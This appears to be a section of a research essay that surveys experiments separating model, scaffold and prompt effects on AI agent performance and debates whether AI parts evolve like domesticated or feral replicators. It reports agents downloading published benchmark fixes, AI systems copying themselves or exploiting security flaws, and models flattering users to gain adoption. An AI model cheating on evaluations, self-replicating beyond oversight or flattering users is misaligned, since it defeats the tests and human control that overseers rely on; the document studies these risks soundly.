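Researchers need repeated runs to estimate ε. An agent can fail a task on one run and pass it on the next with nothing changed, and if each pair runs only once, that chance difference looks like an interaction.

### Five models in five scaffolds

Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open models in OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. The agents had 107 medical tasks of four kinds: calculating risk scores from patient records, finding facts in long case histories, processing clinical data (for example, to find trials a patient could join), and handling insurance claims and referrals in a browser. Each pair of model and scaffold attempted every task three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The variance divided as follows:

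| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Case histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

In every kind of task, the model's share was larger than the scaffold's and the interaction's combined. Chance had the largest share in the clinical data tasks, where agents rarely succeeded. No scaffold was best overall. The leading scaffold was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task. In both, the leading scaffold was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

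Much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the agent submitted an answer at all. In the calculation and case-history tasks, the share of attempts that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. With one Qwen model, for example, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. On questions answered in every scaffold, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

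Wang and colleagues also built a simple scaffold with features they could switch off one at a time. One was a written plan that the model saw at every step. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the browser tasks fell by 18 points, to almost zero, while the Qwen model's stayed at 44%. So a developer who copies this feature into another scaffold may help users of one model and do nothing for users of another.

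### Seven models and unchanged reruns

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, treating the 45 hardest tasks separately from 447 others. They also reran their agents with nothing changed, because a difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. In early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' access.

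These are the numbers of hard tasks that each agent solved out of 45, with reruns after the comma:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
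| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |

Each scaffold came first with two of the models, and two tied for first with the seventh. The scaffolds' average scores across the models differed by at most 1.5 points, which could be chance. In the first round with HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, but in the second round all three scaffolds solved 24 each.

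On these hard tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Liu and Han then checked whether each scaffold had tasks that it reliably won. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each round. The same scaffold won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would give.

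Four of the models also ran on the larger set, where small differences are easier to detect. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Even with 445 scored tasks, a single run could give a misleading result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points behind OpenCode in the first run and a statistically significant 3.4 points behind in the second. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

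Two larger differences remained. OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. The length limit mentioned earlier may explain part of this gap, because it ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts and 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han quadrupled the limit on the affected tasks, the agent succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts instead of 86, though that gain could be due to chance.

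With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. This was the largest gap in 21 such comparisons, so it is probably an overestimate, but OpenCode solved 27 tasks in both runs. On the larger set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with this model.

Anthropic's own scaffold gave Claude Opus 5.5 no advantage on the hard tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on the larger set was not significant. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared vendors' scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with many companies' models, on 80 tasks that included private code. Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher than deepagents with GPT-5.5. Either difference could be due to chance.

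The average for Opus 4.8 may combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from real projects and 23.7 points higher on 19 problems from programming contests. Arjmandi found this pattern only after looking at the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. The model solved 34 of the hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release. As in the test of 35 Qwen Code releases, newer scaffold versions improved results little or not at all when the model stayed the same. The old release cost less than half as much per task, largely because it doesn't turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

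### A small share of single attempts

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, also found little difference between scaffolds. They ran three open models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 programming tasks. These are the percentages that each agent solved:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
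| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The model explained 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and their interaction 0.4%, leaving 65% unexplained. Each agent had only one counted attempt per task, so the unexplained part includes both luck and any tendency of a model to do well on particular tasks.

These shares are not directly comparable with those from the medical tasks. Dan and colleagues analysed single attempts, which either succeed or fail, so task difficulty and luck matter most. Wang and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over many tasks before dividing the variance, which removes differences between tasks and much of the luck. In addition, two of the three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* solved more than 95% of tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly.

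### Costs that owners can see

Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in success rate. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3.2 times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and 4.0 times as much in the rerun, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Token use depends on how much text the scaffold sends at every step, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

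Dan and colleagues also found that the scaffold's effect depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

Owners see the cost on their bills, but they would need many tasks to notice a small difference in success. Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Detecting a 5-point difference four times out of five would take about 445 tasks. Owners who judge scaffolds by their own experience are therefore likely to select for low cost more accurately than for small gains in success.

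### Experiments with large scaffold effects

Other comparisons have found much larger gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are about equally capable. They cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested the same models in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for programming, and in a general-purpose scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in the other scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points.

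A gap of 34 points almost certainly has a cause other than chance. Liu and Han cite a study that ran unchanged agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that the same agent's scores differed by up to 6 points. A published gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be due entirely to chance.

One possible cause is a poor adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark. In another comparison that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap is larger than any of the three on the leaderboard. We can't tell from the leaderboard's scores how much adapters contributed to its gaps. Owners may also mistake a good scaffold for a bad one if it is hard to connect.

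Limits on context can also make a scaffold matter more. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The first kept the full conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The second shortened older tool results as the window filled, and prompted the model to try something else when it got stuck. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 169:

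| Context window | Full conversation | Shortened conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Lewis ran each configuration only once per task, but the gain in the smallest window is unlikely to be luck. In that window, the agent solved 34 tasks only with shortening and 5 only without it, whereas chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers. Three other models also improved in the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

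A window of 20,480 tokens is very small for a coding agent, since Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone would fill about four-fifths of it. With a larger window, a scaffold rarely needs to shorten the conversation. On the medical tasks, Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds summarised the conversation in only 2 to 5% of attempts when models had their normal windows. But when they limited the input to 65,536 tokens in their own scaffold, switching off summaries lowered the Qwen model's success on browser tasks by 39 points.

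### Which models and scaffolds are in the comparison

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores and built three deliberately different scaffolds. The simplest had no error recovery, and the most elaborate checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. Scores on 100 tasks ranged from 52 to 55% with the simplest scaffold and from 60.5 to 65.5% with the most elaborate. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

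The three factorial experiments are easier to compare if we leave out tasks and repeated runs and divide only the remaining variance:

| Experiment | Models | Scaffolds | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five, with widely differing scores | Five existing products | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Dan and colleagues | Three, one clearly weaker | Three existing products | 80% | 9% | 11% |
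| Zhang and colleagues | Three with similar scores | Three built to differ | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The scaffold's share is large when the scaffolds differ greatly and the models don't. The interaction in the last row may be mostly luck, since each score there averages only two runs. If a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, luck alone would typically separate two such scores by about 2.5 points, and the models within each scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

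Biologists have the same problem with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. In a field of genetically identical plants, heritability is zero, although every plant needs its genes to grow. Similarly, if everyone used the same scaffold, the scaffold's share of the variance would be zero however much it helped.

To estimate selection on agents, researchers would need to test the models and scaffolds that people use and give common combinations more weight than rare ones. All three experiments weighted every combination equally.

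### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

An agent's behaviour can vary in ways that a success rate doesn't capture. In the Moltbook experiment described earlier, Wilson and colleagues changed SOUL.md, the model or AGENTS.md and measured what the agents wrote. The size of each part's effect depended on the trait:

| Part changed | Average words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
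|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 92 to 216 | 11 to 20 | 1 to 8 |
| AGENTS.md | 66 to 93 | 5 to 11 | 4 to 11 |

Each row includes the agent with the default configuration. SOUL.md had the widest range for length and disagreement, but the other two parts had wider ranges for the number of communities. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 posted in only one community, while the default agent, which ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, posted in eight.

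The instruction that started each session also differed. The default agent was told to engage according to its SOUL.md personality, while the agents with other models were told only to engage with the platform. The default agent had the lowest average length in the model comparison, so part of that range could come from the instruction. Among the four agents with the same instruction, average length ranged from 96 to 216 words.

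Each configuration was tested with only one agent. Running 400 sessions per agent doesn't make up for this, because a conversation early in the week could influence everything that agent wrote afterwards. One agent whose AGENTS.md gave it no memory between sessions took part in 11 communities, the most of the 13 agents. Wilson and colleagues suggest that having no memory kept it from forming habits, but another agent without memory took part in only five.

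The design also can't measure interactions between persona and model, because all the agents with unusual personas ran on the same model. A persona that made Gemini write 9 words might make Claude write 50. Running each of four personas on each of four models, with three agents per pairing, would take 48 agents and would measure both the interaction and the chance variation among agents with the same persona and model.

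### From performance to copying

These experiments all measured performance or behaviour. None measured how often people copied each part afterwards (*w* in the Price equation).

For example, Qwen3.8-27B solves 8 or 9 fewer tasks in every hundred in OpenCode than in either of the other two scaffolds. If someone running this combination switches scaffolds, OpenCode loses a user. If they blame the model and replace it instead, Qwen loses a user because of a fault in the scaffold. If they raise the length limit or never notice the problem, neither loses a user. The same drop in performance can therefore lead to selection on the scaffold, on the weights or on neither.

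People also replace parts for reasons unrelated to any agent's performance. During Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and served a newer model, V4.1-Flash, under the old name, as Google has done with Gemini models. The replacement may have changed which scaffold was best. OpenCode solved the fewest hard tasks of any scaffold with V4-Flash and the most with V4.1-Flash.

The usage figures available for some models can be a poor measure of copying. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranks models by the number of tokens they process. In Liu and Han's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash read about 3.4 times as many tokens per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. If its users moved from OpenCode to Claude Code, the model could rise in the ranking without gaining users.

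### An experiment that would count the copies

To measure selection, researchers would have to keep following the agents after testing them. They could recruit people who were about to set up an agent and randomly assign each person a model, a scaffold and a SOUL.md. Random assignment would make linkage zero at the start, apart from chance, so no part would benefit from starting with better partners. The researchers would run every combination several times on the same tasks to measure its success and cost, and then let the owners change whatever they liked.

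For the next six months, the researchers would record each change, who made it and whether it was automatic. They would then count the copies of each part in the original agents, in the owners' other agents and in other people's agents. Exact copies of a file are easy to recognise. To find edited copies, they could put a harmless but unusual sentence in each SOUL.md and search for it later, as in the alteration test.

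Suppose scaffolds x and y each started with half of the agents, and after six months there were 1.3 copies of x and 1.1 copies of y for every original. Scaffold x's share would have risen to 54%. This wouldn't show that owners preferred x because it performed better, since they might have liked its appearance or found it easier to install.

To test whether knowing performance affects copying, the researchers could show a random half of the owners how well each combination had done. If those owners copied the successful parts more often than the others did, that knowledge must have affected copying. If they didn't, better measurements alone would probably not strengthen selection for success.

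If 70% of owners kept one scaffold and 60% kept the other, the experiment would need about 700 owners to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need about 2,800 to detect an interaction of the same size, such as a 10-point difference with one model and none with the other.

Closed weights would be the hardest part to study. The experiment could show whether owners kept using a model, but the vendor decides when to retire it, and there are too few vendors to assign randomly to groups. Researchers would instead have to track how many agents used each closed model over several years and check whether vendors kept the widely used ones available longer.

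## Whole agents, model lineages or separate parts as the unit that is copied

Counting copies requires deciding what counts as one copied thing. When an owner duplicates an agent, we can count one copied agent, or we can count a copied prompt, several copied skills, and one more user for the model and the scaffold. Both descriptions are correct, but they can lead to different predictions about what will spread.

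### A good prompt on a weak model

Suppose 90% of users run model A, which succeeds at 70% of tasks, and 10% run model B, which succeeds at 50%. A few B users write a prompt that raises either model's success rate by 20 percentage points, so their agents now succeed at 70% of tasks too.

If people copy a successful agent's model and prompt together, users of model A gain nothing by copying model B with the new prompt, because it is only as good as model A with the old one. Model A with the new prompt would succeed 90% of the time, but nobody has tried it yet. If people can copy the prompt alone, users of model A will add it to their own agents, and it could soon reach nearly everyone.

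*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates 512 users who copy a peer's model and attitude as a pair. There are six possible pairs, combining one of three models with one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The agents play games in which they can help the group or look after themselves. In one game, contributions to a common fund double in value and everyone gets an equal share, including those who gave nothing. A user copies a given peer with a probability between 27% and 73%, depending on which of them earned more.

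A user who wants to copy a peer's attitude must copy the peer's model too. A user's attitude can also change while their model stays the same, but only rarely and by chance. A good prompt could become paired with a better model this way and then spread with it, but users cannot copy a prompt because it works while keeping their own model.

Treating the pair of model and attitude as the unit shows which combinations succeed. In the game with the common fund, when agents played in groups of 64, 89% of users ended up with the Selfish attitude. This included 65% of all users who had it with GPT-5.4 Mini, 16% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Recording only attitudes would have hidden this difference between models. The best model also depended on the game and the group size. In a game about sharing a natural resource, Gemini ended up with 84% of users in groups of 4 but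 only 19% in groups of 64.

Users don't copy the programs that play the games. Each model wrote 512 programs for each attitude in advance, and a user who copies a peer's model and attitude gets a random program from the matching set. Imitators would almost certainly not inherit a lucky mistake in that peer's program. The researchers chose this rule because people usually can't see the strategy their assistant follows. That is reasonable for a strategy hidden inside a model, but an OpenClaw owner can send a friend the exact text of SOUL.md.

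### Trained models as organisms

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* treats each trained model as an organism and examines which differences in the world a model must track to predict text well.

Suppose the same few letters continue one way in Italian and another way in Spanish, and texts in the two languages are equally common. A model that treats the languages as one can at best give each continuation a probability of one-half, which adds one bit to its prediction error at that point. The paper proves that a model can avoid all such extra error only if it never merges situations that continue differently in its training text. If lines of models differ in which situations they distinguish, pass those differences on, and leave more descendants when they predict better, selection will favour lines that make the distinctions that improve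 prediction. The paper assumes these conditions and doesn't measure them in commercial models. Its experiments use small models trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*.

The whole model is a sensible unit for this question because the distinctions are in the weights, and people copy weights whole. The paper also argues that examples in a model's context can't add a distinction that its fixed weights lack.

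A prompt is then part of the organism's surroundings. If a popular prompt spread from one company's model to another's, the theory could represent this only as a change in the tasks given to both models, not as people copying the prompt or one prompt displacing another. Under the theory, fine-tuning a model for each task would also give it a new set of distinctions, so the results for fixed weights would no longer apply.

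### Running instances and their lineages

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) count running instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is all the instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year.

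The policy is a single number, *f*, the probability that an instance spends some of its resources helping humans instead of using them all to multiply. Helping reduces an instance's offspring by a fraction *c* in normal generations. But in some generations, with probability *p*, a failure stops all the instances, and humans choose which ones to restore. If humans restore only those that helped them, and the instances can't restore themselves, a lineage's average growth rate depends on *f* through

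p · log(f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − cf)

This is highest when *f* is *p*/*c*, or 1 if *p*/*c* is above 1. For example, if failures happen in 10% of generations and helping reduces an instance's offspring by half, selection favours lineages that help 20% of the time. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure, while one that always helps survives but produces half as many offspring as it could in every normal generation.

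Grouping instances into lineages makes this result possible. Instances of one lineage fail together, but each decides separately whether to help, so the lineage can spread its risk. Lo and Zhao show that if all its instances acted the same way in each generation, the lineage would gain nothing from mixing helping and not helping, and selection would favour lineages that always helped or never did.

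In Lo and Zhao's equations, the policy belongs to the lineage, whichever part of an agent produces it. But if the helpfulness comes from a system prompt, the prompt can outlast the weights, because an owner whose model stops working can move it to another company's model the same day. The equations leave this out, partly because each failure hits every instance at once and leaves no working model to move to. A helpful prompt could also spread from one model family to another, making both more helpful without either outgrowing the other. In the equations, helping becomes more common only when lineages that help more outgrow those that help less.

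Measuring the population in computing power causes another problem. If a scaffold update doubled the number of tokens that agents used, the measured population of instances would grow even if nobody had set up another agent.

### The song and the singers

An agent's design can outlast all its parts. Suppose a company's agent writes a plan, carries out one step, checks the result and revises the plan. Over two years, the company replaces the model, the scaffold, the prompt and the tools, but its developers build the same loop each time.

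*It's the song, not the singer* (Doolittle and Booth, 2016) discusses holobionts, which are animals or plants together with the microbes that live on them. Many hosts pick up new microbes from their surroundings instead of inheriting them from their parents, so a holobiont often doesn't reproduce as a whole. What the microbes do tends to be more constant than which species do it. In one seaweed species, for example, bacterial communities from different individuals were only 15% similar in species but 70% similar in the functions of their genes. Doolittle and Booth proposed that biologists treat such patterns of activity as units of selection.

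The "song" is the pattern of interactions, such as a series of chemical steps in which one microbe uses what another produces. The "singers" are the organisms that carry it out. Doolittle and Booth argue that a song doesn't need offspring in the usual sense. Because it has existed for a long time, many organisms have evolved that can perform its steps, and they rebuild it when conditions are right. Some versions of the song are rebuilt more often than others, so selection can act on them.

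The planning loop fits this description quite well. Once planning is common, developers train models on records of agents that plan, as Thangarajah and colleagues did with runs in Claude Code. Other developers can then use those models to build planning agents more easily, even with an entirely new scaffold.

But a design that recurs is not necessarily inherited. To count as inherited, it would have to pass the alteration test. If the company's developers added a second check to the loop, teams that had seen it would have to include one in their own loops more often than teams that hadn't.

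Bapteste and Papale give the main reply to Doolittle and Booth in the title of their 2021 paper, "It Is the Song and the Singers". *The Informational Model of the Holobiont* (2026) describes their proposal as a network-based extension of the original idea, with both organisms and processes represented as patterns of interaction. Researchers would then track both the microbes and what they do together.

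A count of agent designs leaves out much of what people want to know. It could show that planning loops had spread to most companies, but not that one vendor's model had replaced another's inside those loops. The design is still a useful unit to count alongside the parts, and it can explain why some new parts succeed.

*The Informational Model of the Holobiont* tracks how often hosts and microbes occur together in a population. It can include associations that don't last long enough to count as something reproduced. The equivalent for agents is to record which parts occur together and how the linkage between them changes, without deciding whether any combination is a unit.

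### Evolvable AI

The virologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry allow for several units of copying at once in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They define their subject as AI systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. An early example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a sealed digital world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and where parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

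They also compare AI systems with bacteria that take in working genes from other bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutations. As an article on the technology site Stuff explains, a language model might go further by predicting which function it needs to survive and replicate, then finding code for it and adding that code to itself. An agent that searched a registry and installed a useful skill without being asked would be a simple version of this.

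The comparison supports treating the parts separately, because the new code would have its own history and the agent that adopted it would not be descended from the agent that used it before.

### Boudry's reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 that AI is domesticated, not feral. Boudry and Friederich had argued earlier, in *The Selfish Machine?*, that people choose AI systems for traits they want, such as obedience, so selection need not make these systems selfish, though it often produces selfishness in nature.

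Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, makes the argument at greater length, partly by examining a system that Müller and colleagues describe as close to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite its code, and tests the new version. Boudry points out that the tests are programming benchmarks that people chose, so people still decide what succeeds. (The replicator there is the agents' code. The weights of the language model that rewrites it don't evolve.)

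Müller and colleagues objected that domestication implies central control. Where weights are open and people share agent templates, copying is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. They wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without any plan. Having many breeders with different tastes may make it less likely that all AI systems evolve in the same dangerous direction.

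The disagreement is partly about what could happen next. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong because people will judge complex systems by their behaviour, and testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry responds that farmers bred animals for millennia without understanding their genetics. But he accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous, and supports a ban on releasing them.

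Boudry is probably right about how most agent parts spread today. People, or software that people set up, do nearly all the copying described in the studies of models, prompts, scaffolds and skills. We can infer little from this about how long people will remain behind the copying, and experiments on self-copying are better evidence on that question than the history of dog breeding.

### What human choice changes

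Domestication concerns who does the selecting, not what gets copied. Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as blind evolution does, so the parts of an agent can be replicators, as crop genes are, even if a person decides on every copy.

People can select the parts of an agent more independently than they can select the traits of a domestic animal. A breeder who likes one dog's coat and another's temperament has to cross the dogs and hope that a puppy gets both, whereas someone who likes one agent's persona and another's skill can copy the two files. The case for treating an agent's parts as separate replicators would be weaker if people always chose agents whole, as breeders choose dogs.

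The parts also have different breeders. Müller and colleagues argue that a company may select its models for docility while the platforms that use them select for engagement or for getting past filters. An agent could then combine weights chosen for caution with a prompt that spread because it kept users talking. Boudry replies that the people who choose such prompts are still breeders with purposes of their own, like tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. That is true, but the weights and the prompt may not both be domesticated, so asking whether "the AI" is domesticated hides the conflict between them.

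The choice of unit also affects the argument about deception. Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. Boudry concludes that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copies don't depend on doing so. That conclusion is too strong even for weights, since a model that flatters its users may attract more of them, and vendors have less reason to retire a popular model.

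It is weaker still for skills. A skill whose description exaggerates what it does may be installed more often than one described accurately. Sometimes an attacker wrote the description for that purpose, and the attacker's intentions explain it. But if many authors write slightly inaccurate descriptions by accident, and owners install the skills that sound most impressive, misleading descriptions will spread even though nobody intended to mislead.

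Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, recommend that risk assessments examine the agentic system around a model as well as the model. Separate copying is a good reason to do so, because a test of the weights can't cover prompts and skills that people will write and spread later.

### Choosing between the units

The best unit depends on how people copy the parts and on what we want to explain:

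| Situation | Better unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company clones agents whole and rarely changes them | The whole agent | Good combinations multiply intact |
| A vendor ships a model and a scaffold that users can't separate | The pair | Nobody can copy one without the other |
| Owners often move personas and skills between models | Each part | A part meets many partners, so its average effect decides whether it spreads |
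| Researchers study what models learn to distinguish | The line of trained models | The distinctions are in the weights |
| One failure can stop every copy of a model | Instances grouped by model | The copies share the risk |
| Developers rebuild an old design with new parts | The design, along with its parts | The design can survive when no part does |

The example with two models and two prompts gives a rough threshold for "often". The best pairing could grow through cloning alone only if owners re-paired fewer than 22% of agents per round. Researchers could estimate both the advantage of a combination in real agents and how often owners break it up.

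Separate parts are also easier to track than whole agents. With 10 models, 20 scaffolds and 100 personas, there are 20,000 possible agents but only 130 parts. Most of those agents would have too few users to measure. If linkage is near zero, researchers can predict a combination's share from the shares of its parts, so they would need to track only the parts and any strongly linked pairs.

The right unit could change if agents began to copy themselves. In their 1995 book on major transitions in evolution, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry noted that things that could replicate independently before a transition can often replicate only as part of a larger whole after it. The parts of today's agents haven't gone through this kind of transition, because people can still copy each part alone. An agent that copied its weights, scaffold and prompt together to a new machine would be closer to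 a single replicator, especially if its copies could no longer exchange parts. But an agent that used a vendor's model through an API could copy only its files and scaffold, and its descendants might run on different weights.
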